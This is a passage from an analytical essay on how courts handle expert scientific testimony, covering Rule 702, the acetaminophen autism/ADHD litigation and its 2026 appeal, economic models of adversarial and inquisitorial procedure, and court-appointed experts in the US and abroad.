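When the Court decided *Daubert*, Rule 702 was one sentence long and did not mention reliability. It let a qualified expert testify if specialized knowledge would help the trier of fact. An amendment in 2000 added three reliability conditions to the text, and another in December 2023 revised them. A qualified expert may now testify if the proponent shows the judge that, more likely than not:

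- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the trier of fact understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";
- (c) it is "the product of reliable principles and methods"; and
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the case.

The 2023 amendment spelled out the proponent's burden. The burden already existed, but the committee that drafts the rules had found that many courts overlooked it. When a party objected that an expert had too little data or had misapplied a method, these courts said that such faults affected only the weight of the testimony, and let the jury hear it. The committee called this a mistake, because (b) and (d) are conditions of admissibility.

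The amendment also changed (d), which had required the *expert* to have applied the method reliably. It now requires the *opinion* to reflect a reliable application of the method, so a judge can stop an expert who uses a sound method but claims more than it supports, such as a forensic examiner who says a match is 100% certain.

### What a judge can check

The best argument for gatekeeping is that checking a chain of reasoning often takes less skill than producing it. A judge who could not have designed a study of PCBs can still see that injecting infant mice with concentrated PCBs is very different from a grown man getting diluted fluid on his arms. She can also see that the experts never explained why the mouse results applied to the man, even after the defendants raised the point. Many useful checks are like this, such as whether a cited study says what the expert claims, and whether the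 expert addressed contrary studies and held them to the same standard as the supporting ones. What a published paper measured is usually not esoteric in Goldman's sense, even when the disease it concerns is. A judge who relies on these checks avoids Brewer's complaint about laypeople, that they choose between experts by credentials or demeanor.

A judge is also better placed than a jury to make these checks. She can spend months reading both sides' expert reports, deposition transcripts and briefs. She also has to give reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal. If she wrongly writes that an expert ignored a study, the losing side can show the appeals court where the expert's report discusses it.

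Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result in *Joiner*, conceded that judges are not scientists but did not think this excused them from examining an expert's method. He wrote that modern life depends on manufactured chemicals, and that because liability can stop a chemical's production, it should fall on the right ones. He recommended that judges get help, for example by questioning experts before trial or hiring specially trained law clerks.

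The argument is weaker when a judge would need expertise to see the fault. Every study has limitations, and it can take years of experience to know which ones matter. The litigation over acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, involved both mistakes that any careful reader could catch and disputes that divide epidemiologists.

### Five experts on acetaminophen

In 2021, scientists and doctors published a statement, with 13 authors and 78 signatories, urging caution about the use of acetaminophen in pregnancy. They did not conclude that the drug caused developmental disorders. Other scientists objected that the evidence was too weak to justify even a warning, and that a warning might lead pregnant women to leave a fever untreated or take something less safe. Within months, parents and children began suing manufacturers and retailers, claiming that exposure before birth had caused autism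 or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The federal cases went to a single judge, Denise Cote in New York, and the parties agreed to deal first with general causation, the question of whether the drug can cause these disorders. If no expert could testify that it can, every case would fail.

Researchers cannot ethically give a drug to pregnant women to find out whether it harms their children, so they mostly rely on *observational* studies, which compare people who happened to take it with people who did not. Such a study can reveal an association but cannot prove a cause. To judge whether an association is causal, epidemiologists often use the Bradford Hill criteria, named after the epidemiologist who set them out in 1965. The Second Circuit's appeal opinion in the case, *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), lists eight of them, following the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence,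 a guide for federal judges.

| Criterion | What the epidemiologist asks |
|---|---|
| Replication | Have different researchers found the association in different populations? |
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? |
| Specificity | Is the exposure linked to only one disease or type of disease? |
| Dose and response | Does more exposure go with more disease, or with worse disease? |
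| Timing | Did the exposure come first? |
| Biological plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism, given current knowledge? |
| Coherence | Does a causal link fit what else is known about the disease? |
| Cessation | Does the disease become rarer when exposure stops? |

No fixed number of favorable answers proves causation, although an exposure that came after the disease cannot have caused it. The epidemiologist must also consider *confounding*, in which something else produces the association. Suppose women with a genetic tendency toward ADHD take more painkillers than other women. Their children might have more ADHD even if the drug were harmless.

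The plaintiffs' main expert was Andrea Baccarelli, an epidemiologist and dean of Harvard's school of public health, who applied the criteria and concluded that the evidence supported causation. Eric Hollander, a psychiatrist, defended Baccarelli's decision to consider autism and ADHD together. Brandon Pearson, a toxicologist, used animal and laboratory studies to explain how the drug might disrupt development. Robert Cabrera, who studies birth defects, did his own Bradford Hill analysis, and Stan Louie, a professor of clinical pharmacy, testified about what dose of the drug was dangerous.

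In December 2023, Cote excluded all five experts because she thought they had not applied their methods reliably, though she found them eminently qualified. That left the plaintiffs with no evidence of general causation, and about 550 cases ended without a trial. Another group of plaintiffs then offered Roberta Ness, an epidemiologist who confined her opinion to ADHD and tried to meet Cote's criticisms. Faegre Drinker's *Plaintiffs’ Second Bite at the General Causation Apple* (2024), a post on the defense firm's blog, reports that Cote excluded her too. Winston & Strawn's *Trio of Tylenol Product Liability Opinions Exemplifies Effective Judicial Gatekeeping* praised Cote's rulings, but the firm represented retailers in the case.

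### The three experts the appeals court restored

On July 13, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, restored the testimony of Baccarelli, Hollander and Pearson. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that Cote had replaced the scientists' judgment with her own on questions about which scientists reasonably disagree.

Cote's first objection was that Baccarelli ran a single Bradford Hill analysis for autism, ADHD and related symptoms. She thought this mixed distinct disorders and made it harder to see how well the studies supported a link to either one. The appeals court answered that epidemiologists often group outcomes, for example in work on air pollution and mental illness, and that Johnson & Johnson, one of the defendants, had done something similar in its own review of the drug. It also noted that Cote had separated the autism studies from the ADHD studies herself.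 But jurors who hear the evidence once may not be able to do what a judge did with months of reading, although the defendants' experts can separate the studies for them.

On several criteria, the court found that Cote had asked for more than epidemiologists do. She faulted Baccarelli because no study had recorded the doses women took, but researchers commonly count days of use instead. She found no biological plausibility because scientists do not know exactly how these disorders develop, whereas the criterion requires only a credible mechanism. She also thought the associations weak. The *risk ratio*, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among the unexposed, was mostly between 1 and 2. Baccarelli replied that epidemiologists accept some causal links with lower ratios, including the one between secondhand smoke and lung cancer.

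The dispute over genes was harder. Two studies of the same population had compared siblings, who share many genes but may have had different exposure before birth. The 2013 study found that the association with ADHD symptoms persisted in this comparison. The 2021 study looked at ADHD diagnoses and found that the association did not persist. Cote wrote that Baccarelli had failed to explain why he treated the two studies differently, and accused him of cherry-picking. The appeals court found his explanation in his report. He had argued that sibling comparisons can hide a real effect, because they may cancel out the genes through which the drug does harm along with the genes that cause ADHD directly. The 2021 study acknowledged that its design might understate the association. If a jury had overlooked Baccarelli's explanation, an appeals court would have had no way to know.

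Another study tested whether fathers' acetaminophen use before conception was also associated with ADHD in their children. If it was, something in the family might be responsible instead of the mother's use in pregnancy. The study did find such an association. Baccarelli suggested that fathers' use might merely reflect mothers' use, since couples share medicine cabinets, and Cote dismissed this as speculation. The appeals court considered his argument reasonable, noting that the study had found the parents' use to be correlated. The two courts disagreed about how much conjecture an expert may use to explain away an unwelcome result, not about anything Cote had overlooked, and the appeals court's view is not obviously the better one.

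The appeals court reinstated Hollander's testimony largely because it had accepted the combined analysis that he defended. Cote had rejected Pearson's testimony because the drug made some animals more active and others less so, and she thought he was treating this inconsistency as unimportant. The appeals court accepted his answer that a change in either direction can be a sign of disrupted development. It also credited him with explaining the negative results. Three of the eight laboratory studies on whether the drug damages nerve cells had found no damage, and he gave a reason for discounting each. In one, the researchers had tested rat cells on the third day, although such cells do not mature until at least the seventh.

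Pearson's answer deserves more suspicion than it got, given *Daubert*'s emphasis on testing. A theory that counts both an increase and a decrease as support is harder to refute than one that predicts an increase, and a jury should hear that. A run of studies showing no change would still count against it.

### The two experts it left out

Cabrera found that every criterion except specificity favored causation, but he did not explain how he weighed them against each other. A juror who rejected one of his findings could not have told whether his conclusion still held. The Second Circuit upheld the exclusion of his testimony, although it acknowledged some evidence that scientists do not always consider such weighing necessary. This fits awkwardly with its view that Cote could not demand more of Baccarelli than epidemiologists demand of one another. She could apparently hold Cabrera to a stricter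 standard because earlier courts had done so. This is partly because abuse-of-discretion review gives trial judges some leeway, and because an account of the weighing helps a jury.

Louie made two plainer errors, which a judge can see without training in pharmacology. He claimed that three studies had found twice the risk of autism and ADHD diagnoses after more than 28 days of use. Two of them had looked at ADHD but not autism, and the third had not looked at diagnoses at all. He also misunderstood the doubled risk, which was an average for women who took acetaminophen for anything from about four weeks to a whole pregnancy, compared with women who took none. If half of the women who took it did so for 30 days and had no extra risk, while the other half took it for 200 days and had triple the risk, the average would still be double even though 28 days of use was harmless.

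Losing Louie may hurt the plaintiffs later. Even if they prove general causation, each of them must show that the drug probably caused his or her own disorder. As a rough guide, if the risk ratio is R and the drug is responsible for the whole of the extra risk, its share of the cases among exposed people is:

(R − 1) ÷ R

With a ratio of 2, the share is one half, and the preponderance standard requires more than one half. Cote discussed a pooled estimate for autism of 1.19, which gives a share of only 16%. Evidence about a particular child could raise or lower that figure, but an expert who can say that the risk doubles would clearly help the plaintiffs.

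### Reliable or correct

The Second Circuit stressed that it was not endorsing Baccarelli's conclusion. It quoted the rules committee's note to the 2023 amendment, under which a party must show that its experts' opinions are probably reliable, but not that they are probably correct. Two epidemiologists could carefully apply the same accepted method to the same studies and reach opposite conclusions about whether the drug causes ADHD. Both opinions may be reliable, even though only one can be correct. A judge who admitted only the opinion she thought correct would be deciding the case herself.

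In practice, it is hard to separate an expert's method from the conclusion. The appeals court in *Joiner* made much the same distinction, and the Supreme Court reversed it, noting that methods and conclusions overlap. A judge often notices a faulty method only because the conclusion looks wrong. Calabresi told trial judges to take a hard look at how experts apply accepted methods without necessarily deciding whether the experts are right, and admitted that this was "easier said than done".

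Calabresi's own approach was to ask repeatedly whether scientists outside the courtroom reason as Baccarelli did. This revives part of *Frye* within the second view. It has *Frye*'s advantage, because a lay judge can find out how epidemiologists work more easily than how they ought to work. It also has *Frye*'s weakness, since a bite-mark examiner could truthfully say that he was as rigorous in court as other bite-mark examiners are in their offices. Calabresi partly guarded against this by warning that an opinion is not reliable merely because other scientists have published the same view.

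Under Cheng's consensus rule, the plaintiffs would probably have lost. Scientists disagreed about whether acetaminophen causes autism or ADHD, and even the 2021 statement did not conclude that it does. A jury would have had to find that the scientific community did not believe in the link, however good Baccarelli's reasons were.

### The dispute since 2023

In an article for Reason, David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, argued that the court in *Rutledge* made three errors. He complained that it relied on *Daubert* and other decisions that predate the amendments, even though the amended text is now the law. He thought it had only pretended to defer to Cote and had decided the matter afresh. Most importantly, he objected to Calabresi's statement that gatekeeping exists to protect juries from "junk science" outside the bounds of ordinary scientific discourse. Bernstein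 argued that nothing in Rule 702 sets so low a bar, and that much unreliable testimony is far from being junk science.

His third criticism is right about that sentence. A judge who took it literally would admit a respectable scientist who had too little data, which (b) forbids. But the Second Circuit did not take it literally, since it kept out Cabrera and Louie, who were both qualified scientists working with published research. The first criticism carries less weight, because the court quoted the current rule in full and discussed the 2023 amendment. The opinion is mixed on deference. Cote's failure to notice Baccarelli's explanation of the sibling studies looks like a clear error that an appeals court should correct, but the disagreement about medicine cabinets does not. Bernstein did not claim to know whether Cote had been right about the experts.

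Lawyers who defend companies have been harsher. Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, argues that the court asked whether the experts' methods were generally accepted when it should have asked whether the experts had applied them reliably. That is hard to reconcile with the decision's many pages on how Baccarelli handled particular studies. Schachtman Law's *Acetaminophen* (2026), also from the defense side, calls Cote's opinion careful and says Cote found numerous departures from scientific standards. Another law firm's alert, Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, more neutrally describes the decision as an attempt to restrain overzealous gatekeeping.

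The opposite worry is that judges are doing the jury's job. Stevens raised it in *Joiner*, where he asked why a judge should exclude qualified experts who had used an acceptable method. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, filed a brief for the acetaminophen plaintiffs. So did three epidemiologists and a group of law professors that included Valerie Hans, who wrote the paper with Saks on how judges and juries evaluate science. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the defendants. Cote's ruling disposed of about 550 cases, so a mistake in it would affect far more people than a single jury's misreading of a sibling study. But hundreds of juries could give contradictory answers on general causation, which is a single scientific question.

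Other appeals courts have divided over which questions belong to the judge. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ordered a new trial on damages of about $20 million. EcoFactor's expert had testified that three companies agreed to pay a particular royalty rate for its patents, but the court read the contracts and found that they did not support him. It held that his testimony failed Rule 702(b), which is a question for the judge. Judges routinely read contracts, so this is an easier case for gatekeeping than *Rutledge*. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert on the cause of a man's cancer and said that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favor of admitting experts.

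Two other rulings were closer to *Rutledge*. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Fourth Circuit criticized a trial judge in a West Virginia case about cancer risk for digging too far into the facts behind an expert's opinion and treating questions of weight and credibility as questions of admissibility. The full court refused to rehear the case. In January 2026, in *Barry v. DePuy*, a patent dispute over tools for spinal surgery, a divided Federal Circuit panel reinstated experts whom the trial judge had excluded, because it thought their alleged faults were for the jury to weigh. Judge Sharon Prost dissented and would have deferred to the trial judge. Bernstein thinks courts have generally moved toward stricter screening since 2023, and regards *Rutledge* as a step back.

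The decision may not be final. Kenvue, which makes Tylenol, petitioned the full Second Circuit for a rehearing, and the defense firm Hollingsworth LLP (2026) announced on August 31 that it would file a brief in support. A party would normally wait for a ruling on such a petition before going to the Supreme Court. If the decision stands, the cases go back to the trial court. The panel suggested that the experts might then address the numerous studies published since Cote's ruling.

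## Third view: let opposing experts argue and the jury decide

If the acetaminophen cases reach trial, jurors will hear Baccarelli explain why he discounts the 2021 sibling study. The manufacturers' lawyers will question him about it, and their own experts can tell the jury why they think he is wrong. On the third view, lay courts should handle disagreements between experts through this kind of exchange. In *Daubert*, Justice Blackmun cited it, along with careful instruction on the burden of proof, in response to the fear that pseudoscience would confuse juries once the general acceptance test was gone.

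Defenders of adversarial testing argue that jurors have less need to understand a field such as epidemiology when someone who does understand it is trying to win the case. The opposing lawyer has months to look for mistakes in an expert's testimony, can hire a specialist to help, and may lose the case if they miss a mistake, while a neutral investigator who misses it loses nothing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller added that hearing two partisans reduces the effect of any bias the decision-maker brings to the case. John Thibaut and colleagues tested this in 1972 by having either one person or two people present the facts, and their results supported Fuller.

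### What questioning can expose

Laypeople can see many faults in expert testimony once somebody points them out. In the acetaminophen litigation, a lawyer could have handed Stan Louie, the pharmacy professor, the three studies he cited and asked him to read out their figures for autism diagnoses, which none of them contained. A lawyer can also expose an omitted study by producing it and asking why the expert's report doesn't mention it.

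Hidden assumptions take more preparation to expose. A cross-examiner could have asked Dennis Carlson, the tire expert in *Kumho*, who else used his two-out-of-four rule, and whether his conclusion would change if he counted the faint signs he had dismissed. Jurors don't need engineering training to see that his conclusion depends on the cutoffs he chose.

Jurors who hear about an expert's earlier statements and fees learn more about the witness than about the science. Suppose the plaintiff's doctor in *Saunders* had said in a deposition that an infection could raise the protein count, and then told the jury that only brain damage could. The jurors would learn that he had changed his answer, but not which answer was right. If he also earned most of his income from testifying for plaintiffs, they would have a reason to discount his testimony.

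The opposing expert can explain why an omission matters, which a lawyer's questions alone may not make clear. If jurors still can't decide, they have the instruction on the burden of proof to follow.

### When rivals reveal the truth

Economists have worked out when a contest between interested parties brings out the facts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the outcome. These people can withhold information but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify anything they disclose. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarize one of the results: if there is always somebody who wants the truth known, whatever it is, then all of it comes out.

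Suppose a bridge collapses and jurors must decide whether defective steel or an overloaded truck caused it. At first they consider the two causes equally likely. There are four independent records, and both sides have all of them.

| Record | Which cause it favors | How many times as likely under that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an old crack | Defective steel | 4 |
| Laboratory test of the steel | Defective steel | 2 |
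| Weigh ticket for the truck | Overloading | 4 |
| Log of recent repairs | Overloading | 6 |

A juror who sees only the first two records multiplies 4 by 2, gets odds of 8 to 1 in favor of a defect, and thinks a defect is 89% likely. If she sees only the last two, the odds are 1 to 24 and she thinks it is 4% likely. When the plaintiff produces the first two records and the steelmaker produces the others, the odds are 8 to 24. She then thinks a defect is 25% likely, which is what the whole file supports.

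This juror is naive because she never wonders what anyone has left out. A more suspicious juror might not need the second party. If she knew that the plaintiff had four records and had shown her two, she could assume that the other two hurt his case. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the subject and the parties' interests. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or remove her need for sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. They are in most lawsuits, because one side pays what the other wins.

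Opposed interests are not enough to bring out the facts if each side can reveal only its own information. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies that each decide whether to let patients find out how well its own drug works for them. If neither does, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival to 40%, so both stay silent. They would behave differently if each could also publish results about the other's drug. A trial is closer to this second situation if each side can get the data it needs to attack the other's evidence.

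### The burden of proof and the search for evidence

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an adversarial procedure, in which two opposing parties present their cases, with one in which the arbitrator investigates the case himself, as judges do in inquisitorial systems. He assumed that the arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties, and still found the adversarial procedure strictly better. The advantage came from the burden of proof, because a court can learn something from a party's failure to prove its case.

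In a simplified example, a court must decide whether a drug is harmful and starts at even odds. If the drug is safe, the company can prove it 80% of the time. If it is harmful, the injured patient can prove it only 20% of the time. Neither side has proof in 20% of cases with a safe drug and 80% of cases with a harmful one, so when neither does, the drug is 80% likely to be harmful. A court that puts the burden of proof on the company will be wrong only when the drug is safe and the company can't prove it, which happens in 10% of all cases. An investigator who finds proof half the time, whether the drug is safe or harmful, and otherwise guesses will be wrong in 25% of cases.

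The result depends on putting the burden of proof on the right party. If the patient has to prove harm, the court errs whenever the drug is harmful and she lacks proof. This happens in 40% of all cases, a much higher error rate than the investigator's. US civil courts generally put the burden on the plaintiff, even when the defendant has the laboratory. Pretrial access to the company's records helps make up for this by giving the patient a better chance of finding proof.

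Shin's comparison assumes that both systems already have their information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would find it. They assumed that nobody can observe how hard an investigator looks, and that the investigator's pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a neutral investigator earns a bonus when the court departs from the status quo. Once he has evidence for the plaintiff, he has a reason to stop looking, because evidence for the defendant would cancel it and lose him the bonus. An advocate for one side has no such conflict. Dewatripont and Tirole concluded that two opposed advocates either produce more information than one unbiased investigator or cost less to motivate.

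That seems to describe lawyers well, but it is less convincing for a salaried judge or a university scientist, who may care about getting the answer right or about what colleagues think of the work. The more an investigator cares about these things, the less a court needs rivals to collect the evidence.

Searching for evidence and disclosing it also costs money. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) examined parties who hold different pieces of evidence and must pay to disclose them, for example by hiring lawyers to sort through documents. A party with moderately helpful evidence may keep quiet because it expects the other side's disclosures to move the judge closer to the truth. In some cases the judge is worse off hearing from a second party, even one with opposite interests. Kartik and colleagues say this qualifies arguments like Shin's.

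Their result reverses when concealment costs money, as when a regulator fines a carmaker for failing to report injuries. Each party then discloses more because the other does. This suggests that a trial's success may depend a good deal on what happens months earlier, when the rules require experts to list their data and answer questions under oath.

### Two laboratory tests

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared the two systems in an experiment published in 2000. In the adversarial version, a referee listened passively while two parties developed and presented the facts. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry. The party who deserved to lose knew a fact that discredited his case. When nobody else knew about it, the inquisitorial version revealed the fact more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the opponent had a clue to what the fact was,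 the adversarial version did better.

Such clues matter for expert evidence because opposing experts often supply them. A lawyer who has never heard of sibling comparisons will not ask about them, but an epidemiologist on the same side can tell the lawyer what to ask.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, then looked at disputes in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Shin's argument requires referees to draw the right conclusion from silence, but these referees did not reason as he had assumed. Adversarial referees were also more inclined than inquisitorial ones to divide the money equally. In the version published in 2004, Block and Parker reported that inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these disputes, the opposite of what Shin's theory predicted. A judge's instructions might help jurors, but the experiment gives little reason to assume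 that laypeople make such inferences unprompted.

### Facts that jurors cannot weigh

Unlike real jurors, the juror in the bridge example knew how much each record should count. In *Saunders*, both sides agreed that the protein count was high but disagreed about what it showed. Suppose the plaintiff's doctor says such a count is four times as likely with brain damage as without it, while the defendant's doctors say it is equally likely either way. A juror who starts at even odds should think brain damage 80% likely if she believes the first doctor and 50% likely if she believes the others, so the plaintiff wins in the first case and loses in the second. Both sides have disclosed every fact, but the verdict still depends on an esoteric statement, in Goldman's sense, that she cannot verify. Milgrom and Roberts's result does not apply here, because it assumes that she can verify what the parties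 tell her.

*Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) studies a court that must choose between the parties' interpretations of the same evidence. An extreme interpretation is less likely to win but pays more if it does. Suppose the evidence best supports damages of $1 million, and a plaintiff who loses gets nothing. If a claim for $2 million succeeds half the time, it is worth $1 million on average. If jurors are so unsure that a claim for $5 million succeeds 40% of the time, that claim is worth $2 million, and the plaintiff's lawyer should look for an expert who will support it. If jurors could tell the two claims apart well enough that the larger one succeeded only 10% of the time, it would be worth $500,000, and the lawyer should prefer the $2 million claim.

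Froeb and colleagues found that, in equilibrium, decisions are biased toward the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at judging which interpretation fits the evidence, or as the amount of evidence grows. This is a problem for the third view, because courts call experts on questions that jurors are bad at judging.

### When one side cannot pay

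This approach also requires both sides to have an expert. If the steelmaker in the bridge case cannot afford an engineer to find the weigh ticket and explain the repair log, the jurors' estimate stays at 89% when the full evidence supports 25%. They will find for the plaintiff with some confidence, and nothing in the courtroom will suggest that they are wrong. In practice, the poorer party is often the injured person or, in a criminal case, the defendant.

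Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But the amount of investigation depends mainly on what the individual can afford, which can lead to large inequalities. The inquisitorial procedure may therefore be better overall, because the state controls all the spending. Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler (2025), in *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about out-of-court settlements. In their model, the adversarial system does better when the parties are evenly matched, but the inquisitorial system does better once inequality exceeds a fairly moderate level. A judge with more control can then limit the bias in what the stronger party presents.

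Both papers are theoretical, so they don't show how many real cases are too unequal for the contest to work. Pooling cases can make the two sides more equal. The acetaminophen families shared experts whom few of them could have afforded alone. Pooling doesn't help a person with an unusual injury, or a defendant whose case depends on one fingerprint.

### Ninety-five specialists against five

Even when both sides can pay, each chooses its own witness. Suppose 95 of the 100 specialists in a field reject the claim that a certain chemical causes a disease. The plaintiff calls one of the five who accept it, and the defendant calls one of the 95. The jurors see two well-qualified people who disagree, and might reasonably conclude that the field is evenly split.

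If the court had drawn two specialists at random, both would have rejected the claim about 90% of the time, and the jurors would have seen such a disagreement less than 10% of the time. When the parties choose, the jurors see a disagreement every time. They would see one even if specialists were split 50 to 50, or if 95 of them accepted the claim, so they cannot learn from it how the field is divided. The disagreement is also easy to arrange. A lawyer who called specialists in random order would reach one of the five who accept the claim after about 17 calls on average, and a lawyer who had read their papers would need fewer.

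Selection alone would produce the even split in this example, where nobody has lied or changed an opinion for money. Experts may also shift their opinions toward the side that hires them.

The Bendectin litigation was more lopsided. Gross writes in *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence* that *Daubert*, one of the Bendectin cases, looked about as easy as a Supreme Court case gets. Yet the families had eight experts to the defense's one, so a juror who counted witnesses would have sided with the families, against the published studies.

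*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that compares the most favorable evidence from each side and an inquisitorial court that averages all the evidence. Neither is always better in the model, since the parties know more but the inquisitor is neutral. When estimates spread evenly around the truth, the two sides' exaggerations cancel out and the midpoint between the extremes is about right. But suppose that seven specialists estimate how much a chemical multiplies the risk of a disease, and answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 3.0. The average is 1.3, but a jury that hears only the lowest and highest estimates and splits the difference will settle on 1.95 because of a single outlier.

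### The defenders' replies

The defendant's lawyer can, however, ask the plaintiff's expert how many colleagues agree with him and confront him with review articles and statements by professional bodies. The defendant's own expert can also describe the state of the field. This would work well in the example of the 100 specialists, at least if somebody had surveyed them. The dissenter would have to concede that he was in a small minority, and could then explain why he thought the majority was wrong. Jurors would hear the arguments and know how many specialists took each side. Where no survey or statement exists, the two experts may disagree about what their colleagues think, as they could under Cheng's consensus rule.

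The burden of proof also offers some protection. If the jury finds the opposing experts equally convincing, the plaintiff loses. That is the right result when 95 out of 100 specialists reject the plaintiff's claim, but the wrong one when 95 accept it and the defendant calls one of the other five.

Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, suggested making lawyers name every expert they had approached before choosing one, to alert the jury to "witness shopping". In Posner's example, the jury might learn that the plaintiff's lawyer had contacted 17 specialists and the defendant's lawyer only one. Schachtman Law's *Law Reviews and Altered States of Reality* dismisses the proposal as untested and out of touch with experience. A lawyer could also get around it by reading what specialists had published and approaching only those likely to agree. Still, the rule would tell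 jurors how many experts each side had approached, which they now almost never learn.

Defenders can also point out that jurors do not hear every expert a party can find. A judge applying *Frye* would probably exclude a theory that 95% of the field rejects, and a judge applying Rule 702 would exclude a dissenter who had too little data or had misapplied his method. This screening keeps out the worst testimony, but it comes from the first two views. Rule 702 also admits a careful dissenter with sound methods, so the jury may still hear one expert on each side of a question that most of the field considers settled.

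Slobogin, in *Lessons From Inquisitorialism*, does not think such safeguards are enough. He considers the American version of the adversarial system a significant cause of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. He proposes that American courts keep the trial but stop treating experts as part of the contest.

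## Fourth view: have the court choose the expert

In the 1901 article where he objected to juries choosing between experts, Learned Hand proposed that jurors hear from a board of experts, or a single expert, whom neither side had called. The board or expert would tell them which general propositions from the field applied to the case, and the jurors would treat these as settled and decide everything else. In *Saunders*, such a board might have explained what a high protein count shows about the brain, and the jury would have decided whether the plaintiff was telling the truth about his symptoms.

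Courts that choose experts today rarely go as far as Hand wanted. The expert usually gives an opinion that the judge or jury may reject, and the parties can often respond with their own experts.

### An expert who owes nothing to either side

In *Rule 706*, Charles (2016), a Pennsylvania trial judge, quotes the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who blamed distrust of expert witnesses on the fee that one party pays and on the early consultations in which the expert becomes committed to that party's view. A court-appointed expert has no client to consult or please. Charles also quotes Steven Moss, a former expert witness who had persuaded himself that he could ethically argue for his client because the other side's expert would do the same. A court-appointed expert cannot count on an opposing expert to supply what the testimony leaves out.

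Goldman's formula supports the proposal too, because it gives little weight to an expert whom a lawyer chose for a known opinion. If a judge appoints a neurologist before anyone knows the neurologist's opinion, that opinion could favor either side, so jurors can learn more from it.

The court may also get a truer picture of the field. In the earlier example, 95 of 100 specialists rejected a claim, but the jury heard one expert on each side. A court that picked one specialist at random would get a member of the majority 95% of the time. If the field were more evenly divided, say 60 to 40, the court would pick someone from the minority 40% of the time, and jurors who heard only that expert might not realize that there is a dispute. A panel is more informative, because four specialists picked at random would disagree among themselves about 85% of the time if the field split 60 to 40, but only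 19% of the time if it split 95 to 5. However, real courts do not pick at random, and members of a panel may influence each other.

### How a US court appoints an expert

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint an expert at a party's request or on her own initiative. She orders the parties to give any reasons against an appointment and may ask them for names. She can appoint someone both sides accept or choose someone herself, but the person must agree to serve. The expert must tell the parties what he finds. Either side may depose him, call him to testify, and cross-examine him, and the judge may also call him to testify.

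In criminal cases, the expert is paid from public funds. In most civil cases, according to Justia's *Rule 706*, the parties pay in whatever proportions the judge sets, and the fee then counts as part of the costs of the lawsuit. The economist J. Gregory Sidak, whom Judge Richard Posner appointed as a neutral expert on damages in a patent case, argues in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013) for wider use of the rule.

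The judge decides whether the jury learns who appointed the expert. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 706 Commentary*, the committee that drafted the rule called this disclosure "essential if the use of court appointed experts is to be fully effective". FindLaw's *Assisting the Court* cautions that jurors who know may defer too much, while jurors who don't may have trouble deciding how far to trust the witness. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706* limits the appointments themselves, barring a judge from appointing an expert of the court's own selection on a question for the jury unless some other law allows it.

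Because the parties can still call their own experts, the jurors may hear three experts disagree instead of two. They still face Hand's problem of having to choose, but in a milder form, because they know that one of the three has no client. Goldman thinks a novice can use that as a reason to believe one expert over another.

A judge can appoint a *technical adviser*, who explains the science to her and normally does not testify. Rule 706 does not govern advisers, so the parties have no automatic right to see the advice or question the adviser. A judge can also appoint a *special master* to do part of the court's work, such as holding a hearing and reporting the results, much as Joseph Lisa did in *Olenowski*.

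### England, France and Germany

Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules in England, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party who pays. When both sides want expert evidence on an issue, the court can order them to use a *single joint expert*. The parties choose the expert together or, if they cannot agree, the judge can choose from a list they supply. Both sides send instructions, usually share the fee, and may send the expert written questions about the report. This suits questions such as what it would cost to repair a roof. A party with a good reason to dispute the report can ask permission to call another expert, but the judge may refuse if the expense is out of proportion to what is at stake.

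German and French judges have more control. In Germany, the judge decides whether a disputed issue needs an expert. According to an account that Charles quotes, the judge may invite the parties to nominate someone but more often chooses alone. The expert normally writes a report and can be called to court to answer questions about it. The court treats a report that a party commissions itself as part of that party's argument. In France, the judge sets the questions and often picks the expert from an official list. Both sides may attend the expert's investigation, and the expert must take account of their comments before filing a report. If *Kumho* had arisen in France, the judge could have sent one engineer to examine the tire in front of both sides. The expert's conclusion does not bind the judge in either country.

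Australian courts developed *concurrent evidence*, nicknamed "hot-tubbing", which changes how experts testify but usually leaves the parties to choose them. Before trial, the experts in a field meet and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. At trial they take the oath together, and the judge leads them through the disagreements. Each expert explains their view and can question the others, and the lawyers can also ask questions. At such a hearing, Baccarelli and an epidemiologist for the drug companies could argue directly about the sibling studies, without a lawyer having to understand the point first.

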